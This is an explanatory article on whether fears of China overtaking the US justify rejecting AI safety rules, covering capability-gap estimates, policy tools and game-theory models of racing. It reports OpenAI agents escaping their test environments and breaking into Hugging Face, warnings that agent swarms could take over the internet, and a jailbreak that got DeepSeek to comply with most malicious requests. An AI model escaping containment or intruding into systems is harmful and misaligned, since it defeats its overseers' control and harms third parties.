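# AI safety advocacy against national-security and China-race arguments

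## The AI industry, its critics and the claim about China

AI safety advocacy is the effort to make governments and companies reduce the risk of large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Advocates include researchers, campaign groups, politicians of the left and right, and some employees and executives of AI companies. In the United States, they all meet the same objection, that China will get ahead if America slows down. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026), an explainer for the *Washington Post*, put this first among the arguments against regulation. Anti-smoking campaigners seldom faced a similar objection, because cigarette production was not seen as a source of military power.

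### Who builds frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The cost of the computing power needed to train one keeps the number of developers small, at least in the United States. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the US frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also making their own models. China has many more developers. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, while Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and many others have their own model families. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong model in June 2026 that was trained entirely on Chinese chips.

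The leading American labs mostly keep their models proprietary and offer access through their own services. Chinese developers more often publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. No government can recall a model once its weights are on the internet. A rule that applied to three American companies would cover most frontier AI development in the United States, whereas any agreement with China would have to hold for dozens of firms, some of them almost unknown abroad a year earlier.

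People who follow the subject agree that the United States and China lead in AI, but disagree about how far apart they are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single index. By that index, American developers have made every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined up to then, on nine benchmarks and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. On the tests DeepSeek itself selected, the lag had appeared to be about two months.

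Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a very different impression. In the passages that Business Today (2026) quoted, the performance gap has "effectively closed", the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and by March 2026 the best American model led by only 2.7%. Much of this conflict probably comes from the choice of tests, which greatly affects the size of the measured gap. When every strong model scores near the top of a test, a real difference in ability shows up as a few points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI recorded 90% for DeepSeek's model and 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%.

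An American lead of seven or eight months looks like the better estimate for difficult tasks that developers cannot prepare for. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese labs may lag by up to nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. A country that is behind in capability can still win customers on price. DeepSeek's model cost less to run than the nearest American equivalent on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them.

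### What the critics ask for

The demands range from mild to severe. Testing means examining a model for dangerous abilities, preferably by someone the developer does not control. Leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic have expressed support for independent watchdogs to assess how companies develop their models, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Disclosure means companies tell the public or a regulator what they are building and what their tests found. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University who studies AI regulation, told Phillips that more transparency was "the one surefire thing" available. Licensing would go further by requiring a developer to get a government's permission before training or releasing certain models, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine.

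Other proposals would change the pace of AI development itself. In a slowdown, companies would advance more gradually, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged in September 2026. A halt would stop some kinds of development for a fixed period or until some condition is met. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed a pause that would last until Congress creates an oversight agency. Some politicians also want a "kill switch" that could turn off a company's AI products in an emergency.

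The reply about China applies more strongly to some of these demands than to others. Publishing test results takes a developer some staff time and may cause some embarrassment. A one-year halt would more than erase the lead that Epoch AI and CAISI estimate if Chinese developers ignored it. Opponents do not always distinguish between the two demands, and can easily use a phrase that fits a moratorium in a debate about reporting requirements.

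The critics also differ in their politics. Sanders and Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, spoke separately at the same Washington event in September 2026, and both called for restrictions. Mike Rogers, a Republican former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, argued for acting before a crisis.

### The tools of policy

Most of the fights over these demands involve five instruments.

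A state law binds companies that do business in the state, wherever their headquarters are. Few companies want to build a separate product for each state, so one large state can in practice set a rule for the country. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the industry group Chamber of Progress, complained to NPR that Democratic states were doing this. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a group that promotes marriage and family life, praised Texas, Florida and Utah for acting while Congress did not.

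An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government. It needs no vote in Congress, so a president can issue or cancel one quickly. In October 2023, President Biden signed an order on AI, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Preemption is a federal law or policy that overrides state laws on the same subject. The Trump administration wants to preempt state AI laws. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order issued that December, opens with the claim that American leadership in AI promotes national and economic security. According to a later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order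 is meant to protect innovation from inconsistent and costly state rules. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, so the larger contest is in Congress. Campaigners may need years to pass laws in several states, and one federal act could override them all.

Export controls are government limits on foreign buyers' access to goods such as advanced AI chips. Unlike the other tools, they aim to slow the rival, so someone who fears losing to China can consistently support them and oppose domestic safety rules. Their effectiveness is less certain, given that Meituan managed without American chips.

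A treaty is a binding agreement between states, and in the United States it needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. It is the only one of the five instruments under which China itself would accept a duty to hold back. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that the companies would need their government's help with international coordination.

### The race argument and the competitiveness argument

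Proponents of the race argument claim that advanced AI will give the leading country power over others, including military power, and that a rule that slows American developers will leave Chinese developers free to continue. They conclude that the rule would give China a harmful advantage and that lawmakers should reject it.

The unilateral-handicap objection holds that an AI rule burdens only the country that adopts it, because its rival will not adopt the same one. House Speaker Mike Johnson made this argument in September 2026, when NPR reported that he ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China and that has serious national security implications". The argument's premise appears in the Trump administration's *AI Action Plan*, which describes a race for global dominance in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic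 and security benefits.

Johnson did not deny that AI is dangerous. He called it serious, said that it had to be done safely, and told the companies that they could slow down by themselves if they wished. The race argument is so durable because a person can believe every warning about AI and still prefer that the dangerous technology be American. Campaigners could refute other objections to regulation, such as that Congress is too slow and clumsy for the task or that the worst fears are a "hoax", in Trump's word, and leave the race argument untouched. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas more or less expressed this preference when he said he would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones. Cruz was also working on a bipartisan bill about catastrophic risks, so someone can hold this preference without opposing every rule.

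The competitiveness argument is older and narrower. It predicts that a rule will drive jobs, sales or investment to foreign firms, and does not concern national survival or military power. When Representative Kat Cammack of Florida said that companies could not survive under 50 different state frameworks, she was complaining about business costs, not about China.

One way to distinguish the competitiveness argument from the race argument is to imagine that the rival is a friendly country. If a strict American rule sent customers to a British company, the competitiveness argument would be just as strong, since American companies would still lose the sales. The race argument would no longer apply, because few Americans regard a stronger Britain as a danger. Lawmakers can also soften a commercial loss with subsidies, tariffs or a slow phase-in, and weigh whatever loss remains against the rule's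 benefits. They have no comparable way to compensate a country for military inferiority, if the rule would in fact cause it. People who make the race argument also claim to speak for the whole public, including those the rule is meant to protect, while the competitiveness argument is made mainly on behalf of an industry and its workers.

In practice lobbyists move from one to the other. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, traced this shift through debates over antitrust law. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, a worry that was then mostly commercial. In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper on the national-security dangers of the antitrust bills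 then before the House. It complained that limits on mergers would bind American firms but not their foreign rivals, which is the unilateral-handicap objection. A similarly worded letter from former senior defence officials followed, and the news outlet Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations that the big technology companies funded or were otherwise linked to. Such ties do not make an argument false, but they give legislators reason to ask whether a new danger has appeared or an old objection has been restated in stronger terms.

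People on both sides of the debate invoke the rivalry with China. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans for and against a slowdown both wanted to hold China back. Here, the term "race argument" covers only the use of that rivalry as a reason to reject a rule.

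### Four kinds of protection

An industry can draw protection from national security in four ways, and the race argument is only one of them.

- The race argument makes a rule look dangerous because of what a rival would gain, as in Johnson's case against a moratorium.
- Secrecy and legal exemption keep facts from critics or place an activity outside ordinary law. For decades the US government withheld information about pollution from its nuclear weapons plants and maintained that hazardous-waste law did not apply to them.
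- Political dependence on contracts and jobs gives legislators a local reason to defend an industry, whatever they think of its purpose. The F-35 fighter aircraft has suppliers in most US states.
- The disloyalty charge is aimed at the critics themselves and accuses them of serving the rival, knowingly or not. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, offers a mild version in the title; opponents of the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s made harsher ones about Moscow.

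These protections often occur together, but an industry can have any of them without the others. A factory that makes army trucks may have the firm support of its member of Congress while keeping no important secrets, and nobody calls its critics foreign agents. The frontier AI companies, by contrast, sell their products openly, let outsiders test much of what they sell, and employ few people compared with a major weapons programme. They are protected by the race argument, supported occasionally by the charge that their critics are disloyal. Military contracts and data centre construction may in time also bring them secrecy and the political support that comes with local jobs.

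The difference matters to campaigners because a response that works against one protection may not work against another. Good evidence about Chinese capabilities bears on the race argument but doesn't address a town's fear of losing its factory. A lawsuit can force the release of secret documents without settling which country is ahead. When campaigners are accused of disloyalty, the speaker may matter more than the evidence, because a former intelligence chairman such as Rogers is harder to accuse than a peace activist.

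### Winning in one country

To succeed against this defence, a campaign in one country has to obtain a binding rule, rather than a sympathetic hearing or a company's promise, and then keep it. The rule has to outlast the next president, which Biden's order did not, and Congress must not preempt it. Even a rule that survives at home may achieve little if the dangerous work moves abroad, which economists call leakage. A campaign that defeats the race argument in a legislature may still have to deal with the fact that another country is building the same technology a few months behind.

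## The race argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the race argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The proposed rule would slow American developers.
2. China would not slow down, and so would gain ground.
3. The gain would last long enough to matter.
4. China's advantage would do more harm than the rule would prevent.
5. Lawmakers should therefore reject the rule.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. A legislator who is 80% confident in each, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 41% confident that all four are true. The premises must also hold for the specific rule under debate, such as a reporting requirement or a one-year halt.

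Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, tried to refute the race argument on its own terms by asking whether deregulation makes a country safer. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds three assumptions in it. The "durable lead" assumption is that a burst of unregulated speed produces a lasting technological gap. The "low drag" assumption is that safety rules take enough time or money for their removal to matter. The "net strategic benefit" assumption is that reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away. He has no separate assumption about how China would respond to an American slowdown, which much of the argument in 2026 has been about.

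### How much a rule slows developers

The delay caused by regulation is a greater burden than the expense. A company can hire more lawyers, but it cannot recover a month spent waiting for approval, and the leading models are only a few months ahead of their followers. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a 2025 hearing on the AI race, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". China's own experience partly supports his view. Research that Abiri cites found that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months during a security assessment. Drug approval takes even longer. Abiri counts American drug regulation as a success because the median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9, but a 9.9-month review would use up the whole American lead in AI.

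A duty to report is a much lighter burden. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan 2026), testimony to a House committee, put the planned 2026 spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. If ten developers each spent $100 million a year on safety reports, surely more than they would need, the total would be about 0.15% of that. Some developers evidently find the burden tolerable. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed an Illinois bill in May 2026 that would require such reports, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. Large firms may welcome a rule that weighs more heavily on small competitors, so their support doesn't prove that the rule is no burden to them, but they would be very unlikely to back one that they expected to make them lose their lead.

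Haste can also cause delays. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, cites the example of OpenAI, whose agents escaped their test environments during the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have since set the company back by weeks to months.

Abiri makes a bolder claim, that well-designed rules often speed up innovation, but his evidence for it is weak when applied to AI. IBM more than halved the time it spent clearing data for use by adopting data standards in its own business, not by obeying a safety law. Britain's financial regulator authorised firms 40% faster through a supervised trial scheme than through its usual process, which shows only that a light process is quicker than a heavy one. He also presents a survey of investors about digital assets as early evidence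 on AI regulation. Abiri doesn't need the bolder claim, because the race argument against a reporting rule fails at its first premise if the rule places almost no burden on developers.

| Rule | Delay to expect | What an opponent still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing test results | Little or none | That staff time, or what the reports reveal, could change who leads |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Little, unless they can block a release | That they would hold up work or leak secrets |
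| Government approval before release | Weeks to most of a year | That the review adds to the developer's own checks, and that China would use the time |
| One-year halt on training | Twelve months | That China could keep advancing without new American models to learn from |

### Whether China would gain ground

In January 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Biden's order had hamstrung American companies without asking whether China would do the same. He added, "Obviously not." A year later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei held much the same view. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that Amodei then considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

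Beijing's conduct partly supports this view. Chinese regulators proposed in 2023 to license generative AI services in advance, then dropped the blanket requirement from the final rules. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and foundational software.

Yet China does regulate AI. The 2023 rules kept algorithm filings, security assessments and a duty to uphold "core socialist values", and 346 services had registered by March 2025. In the same Politburo session, Xi warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Abiri rightly concludes that the lawless Chinese industry described in American speeches is largely a myth. But the Chinese rules mostly govern the content that public services may produce and do not limit how capable a model a company may train, so they are poor evidence that Beijing would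 match an American halt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did tell CNBC in May 2026 that the two governments would set up some kind of AI safety protocol, though he said only the American lead had made it possible.

A better objection is that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, distillation and the use of American models in research. They argue that the relevant question for a slowdown is how large the gap would be if American companies eased off. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise argues that a slowdown in the United States alone would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have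 weaker American models to draw on.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, illustrates the dependence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the analyst Chris McGuire relays the White House's statement that Moonshot trained the model on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from American labs. The model often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. But McGuire adds that distillation replaces only part of the training process, and Chan told the committee that Chinese labs also make genuine innovations, which American researchers recognise. An American slowdown would therefore probably slow China too, though by less than it slowed the United States, and nobody has measured the difference. A short delay would shrink the American lead by less than the length of the delay, but a long one could still eliminate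 it.

### How long an advantage lasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defended this premise in 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and compress years of progress into months, which could turn a country's small lead into overwhelming military superiority. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes a similar mechanism, in which more computing power lets a lab run more experiments, the experiments yield better algorithms, and the resulting models help build their successors. Anthropic thinks that with tighter chip controls and action against distillation, democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Even a few months can be valuable. With early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese state would have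 had the first chance to exploit flaws like these.

Abiri replies that leads in AI vanish too fast to justify the risk. His main figures come from Stanford's 2025 index. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Later reports also described a closing gap. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October.

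These numbers cannot all belong to one series, since a "record low" of 6% came 16 months after a gap of 1.7%. They also measure differences in scores, not time. If Chinese models followed exactly the same path as American ones seven months later, the gap in scores would be wide while both were climbing quickly and narrow once both approached the top of the test, but the lag would always be seven months. Something like this has probably happened. In July 2026, McGuire estimated a lag of six to eight months, in line with what Epoch AI and CAISI had measured. A headline figure from Mozilla, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, is lower.

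The gap in scores is also wide on a harder test. The American and British governments' AI institutes examined Kimi K3's hacking ability in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

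Abiri is right that no capability stays exclusively American for long, but his evidence does not show that the American lead has collapsed. The United States has kept a short lead by developing new capabilities as others match its old ones. Abiri also cites the falling cost of training a model as good as GPT-3, from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022. That drop helps followers match older models, but it does not make the next frontier model cheap to train.

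Rapid catching up also counts against the race argument, because the United States could quickly erase a lead that China gained from an American slowdown. It would be well placed to do so because it has far more computing power. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Parrack puts the overall American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. A single leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. On the nine-to-one estimate, if China devoted half its computing power to research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5).

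That calculation depends on the chip controls, and their long-run effect is uncertain. Chan testified that domestic chips supplied nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. He thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term and may speed up Chinese chipmaking later. Parrack also warns that China could erase much of the American lead overnight by stealing a model's weights, and sees a slower pace as a chance to improve security. On present evidence, a small Chinese lead would probably be temporary, except in Aschenbrenner's scenario. That scenario looks less remote than it did in 2024. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build its successors has drastically accelerated progress since about the summer.

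### Three races and the sale of chips

Politicians who speak of "the AI race" may mean any of three contests. The first is the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The second is the race for adoption, in which countries compete to spread AI through their own economies and sell it abroad. The third is the race for military use, in which countries compete over how well their armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI.

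Washington's policy grew largely out of the race to AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, after 2021 and 2022, a general worry about misuse became a worry that China would reach AGI first and win "unspecified advantages".

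The Chinese government appears to be competing mainly on adoption. Chan testified that its policymakers do not aim at AGI. Their 2017 development plan and the later "AI Plus" initiative focus on using AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and the latest five-year plan prioritizes robots. The official account of Xi's 2025 study session also stressed practical applications. However, some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk of AGI, China's security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence, and outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from published texts. Still, if Chan is right, a rule that covered only the training of the largest American models would affect the race Beijing cares about least, and an American win in that race would not decide the others. Anthropic, which ranks raw capability first, concedes that China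 could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply.

Both sides of the dispute over selling Nvidia's chips to China say they want to beat China, but their positions depend on which race they mean. Amodei opposes sales because he has the race to AGI in mind. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that there was "no reason to give a giant boost" to its AI industry during the critical period. His company, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in tighter controls because they would hold back its Chinese competitors. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, has also argued against giving China access to Nvidia's most advanced chips.

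Supporters of sales, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, want Chinese developers to keep building on American technology and fear that a ban will give Huawei the market. They have some evidence in Chan's testimony that the controls have pushed Chinese labs to work with domestic chipmakers on a closed system that excludes American products. Chan would still keep the controls on advanced chips, while putting most of the effort into strengthening American AI. For people worried mainly about military use, who buys the chips matters as much as which chips are sold, although the Chinese army already buys commercial AI systems.

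An official can reasonably support or oppose selling China the chips that its labs most lack. But it is hard to defend supporting those sales while rejecting a safety rule on the grounds that every month at the frontier counts, because the sales would probably narrow the American lead far more than a reporting requirement could.

### Which harm is greater

Anthropic's paper makes a serious case that Chinese leadership in AI would be dangerous. Dictatorships have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI may remove that need. In Xinjiang, state agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data on a large scale. The Chinese army has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Chinese models also tend to have weaker safeguards. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round a model's restrictions, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied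 with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also decide wars. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of those factors.

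That last question matters most for safety rules, because some of the harm they prevent is to national security. Abiri expects unregulated development to help foreign propagandists and hackers in the near term, then makers of biological weapons, and eventually to produce systems that nobody controls. After the Hugging Face break-in, Amodei warned that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. An American company's agents carried out that break-in, so America's lead did not protect against it.

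The comparison depends on how much a rule changes each risk, as well as on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose, for illustration, that a reporting rule cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in a thousand and raised the chance of Chinese dominance by one in 100,000. The rule would do net harm only if Chinese dominance were more than 100 times worse than the catastrophe. A long halt that China ignored might raise the chance of Chinese dominance much more, and could do net harm. When Cruz said he preferred American killer robots to Chinese ones, he compared the outcomes but not their probabilities.

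Some of the people most worried about China want a lead partly to gain time to make AI safer. Aschenbrenner argued that a comfortable margin would leave time for safety work at the critical moment. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress while the United States kept its lead. He immediately committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. People who hold this view see the rivalry with China as a reason to restrict chips and guard model weights, but only sometimes as a reason to reject a safety rule.

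Even if all four premises hold, they don't by themselves justify rejecting the rule. Lawmakers can set a deadline for reviews, exempt research that never leaves the laboratory, or offset the lost time by enforcing chip controls more strictly. They can also make the rule depend on what China does. An opponent of the whole rule has to show that none of these changes would keep most of its benefit while making its drawbacks acceptable.

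## When one side's restraint pays: simple models of the race

Whether a country gains by slowing its AI developers depends partly on what its rival does, and the same is true for the rival. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. Its models leave out nearly everything specific to the United States and China, but to use them, anyone making the race argument has to state how large the shared danger is and how bad second place would be.

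In a security dilemma, two states make each other less safe by arming, even if neither wants war. One arms to protect itself, and its neighbour arms in response because it cannot tell whether the first is preparing to defend itself or to attack.

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore inform, and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. Promising to stay silent doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

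In an assurance game, or stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter waits for the stag if he trusts his partner to stay, and otherwise goes after a hare. Neither gains by deserting a partner who stays, so trust can be enough to keep them cooperating. People who make the race argument usually treat AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, whereas many advocates of a slowdown think it is, or could become, a stag hunt.

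### A worked example

Suppose two countries can each race or hold back. Leading is worth +5, being behind is worth −15, and being level is worth 0. Each country that races adds a probability p of a catastrophe worth −100 to each. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| What happens | Payoff to our country | If p is 3% | If p is 10% | If p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
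| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only our country races | 5 − 100p | 2 | −5 | −15 |
| Only the rival races | −15 − 100p | −18 | −25 | −35 |
| Both race | −200p | −6 | −20 | −40 |

If the rival holds back, our country gains 5 points by racing but loses 100p, so racing is better only when p is below 5%. If the rival races, our country avoids the 15-point loss from falling behind by racing too, but it still loses 100p, so racing is better when p is below 15%.

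Below 5%, racing is better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 3%, both countries race and get −6, although both would get 0 if they held back. Between 5% and 15%, each country should do what the other does, as in a stag hunt. At 10%, our country should hold back if it thinks the rival will probably do the same, but at 6% it would have to be more than 90% sure that the rival will. Above 15%, holding back is better even if the rival races.

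Now suppose being behind counts as a loss of 40 instead of 15, as it might for someone who expects a Chinese lead to be permanent. The upper limit rises to 40%, but the lower one stays at 5%. Greater fear of China therefore gives our country no new reason to race if China is holding back. But it does mean our country needs more confidence in China before holding back itself. At a p of 10%, it would now need to be about 86% sure that China would hold back too.

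The result also depends on how the risks add up, because restraint by one side makes sense only if it reduces the danger even while the other side races. If a single racer were enough to create the whole danger, our country could not reduce it by holding back, and should race however large p was. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports a similarly bleak result, in which the fear of coming second keeps players racing regardless of the size of the disaster.

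### Teams that cut corners

Countries and companies can also race more or less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

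A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on its enmity towards that rival. At an enmity of 0, it values the rival's success as much as its own, and at 1 it considers that success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors solve the model for the safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its own.

In one scenario, enmity is full, capability ranges from 0 to 1, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Two teams then each choose a safety level of 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, the chance falls to zero.

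The risk rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know their own and each other's capability, because the leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows, and two teams drawn at random are often close in capability. Extra competitors can reduce the danger in exceptional cases where each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than haste. Only weak teams cut corners in those cases, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

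Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified by making enmity the same between all teams and by having the teams go straight to their final choices without reacting to each other over time. For the dispute about China, a more serious limit is that enmity stops at 1, so the model cannot represent someone who thinks a victory for Beijing would be worse than an AI disaster. The model also assumes that the first powerful AI settles the contest.

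Sharing some kinds of information can still make a race safer. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that can each stop for good but learn only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is too long, both may race forever, even when either would have stopped on seeing the other stop immediately. Knowing that a rival is close behind tempts a team to cut corners, whereas knowing that it has stopped makes stopping safer. Even that knowledge can backfire at middling levels of trust, because fast news tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

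### Is it a stag hunt?

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the great powers would do better not to race, even on selfish grounds. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing could accept. A country scores 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Only the order of the numbers matters. They then lower the score for a mutual race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the score for racing alone to 3 because they doubt that a narrow lead would bring world domination. They also raise the score for mutual restraint to 5 because of the benefits of cooperation, which turns the game into a stag hunt.

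The argument depends heavily on that 5. Without it, racing alone and mutual restraint tie at 3, and if the other country races, racing still beats holding back by 1 to 0, so a country would lose nothing by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached the same result more easily through the risk that a lone racer also causes a catastrophe, for which they deduct little. In the worked example, this deduction alone produces a stag hunt once p passes 5%.

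Even in the final version of their model, the best reply to a rival that races is to race. They take no position on what to do about a rival certain to race no matter what, because they consider such certainty unrealistic and think racing makes the other side more likely to race. That is a reasonable answer to people who assume the worst about China, but if those people are right, it doesn't answer the objection that restraint is a unilateral handicap.

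*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three ways a race could harm the country that starts it: a rival could overtake it, the race could lead to war, or people could lose control of AI. In the worked example, the −15 represents being overtaken, which a country that races is gambling it can avoid. The shared loss of 100 covers war and loss of control.

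Rendall and colleagues argue that uncertainty could lead to war. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think, and a state that feared permanent defeat might strike first. The researchers see reasons to doubt a preventive war for now, since leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. They think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

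Like Chan, they doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint to beat China could prompt it to start racing, another example of the security dilemma.

### The hawkish reply

A hawk can accept all this arithmetic and answer that p is small, and the surveys that campaigners like to cite don't settle whether it is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a state which races to superintelligence and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. (Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.) The paper bases this figure on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to a disaster on that scale. But those researchers were estimating the total risk from AI, while p is only the risk that one country adds by racing.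 If the total were 10%, and racing accounted for half of it, split evenly between two countries, p would be 2.5%, and both should race on the original numbers.

A campaigner could reply that a loss of 100 is far too low for human extinction. If the shared loss is 1,000, the limits fall to 0.5% and 1.5%, and a p of 2.5% is enough to justify holding back alone. People who seem to disagree about probabilities may instead disagree about how much worse extinction is than Chinese dominance.

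Hawks can also argue, as Aschenbrenner does, that winning makes everyone safer because the leader can spend some of its lead on safety work. If the alternative is a careless Chinese leader, America might lower the total danger by racing. Its p would then be negative, and it should race whatever the stakes. This argument gets some support from the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader with a large known lead takes more precautions. Faster progress also gives safety researchers more capable systems to study and use as assistants.

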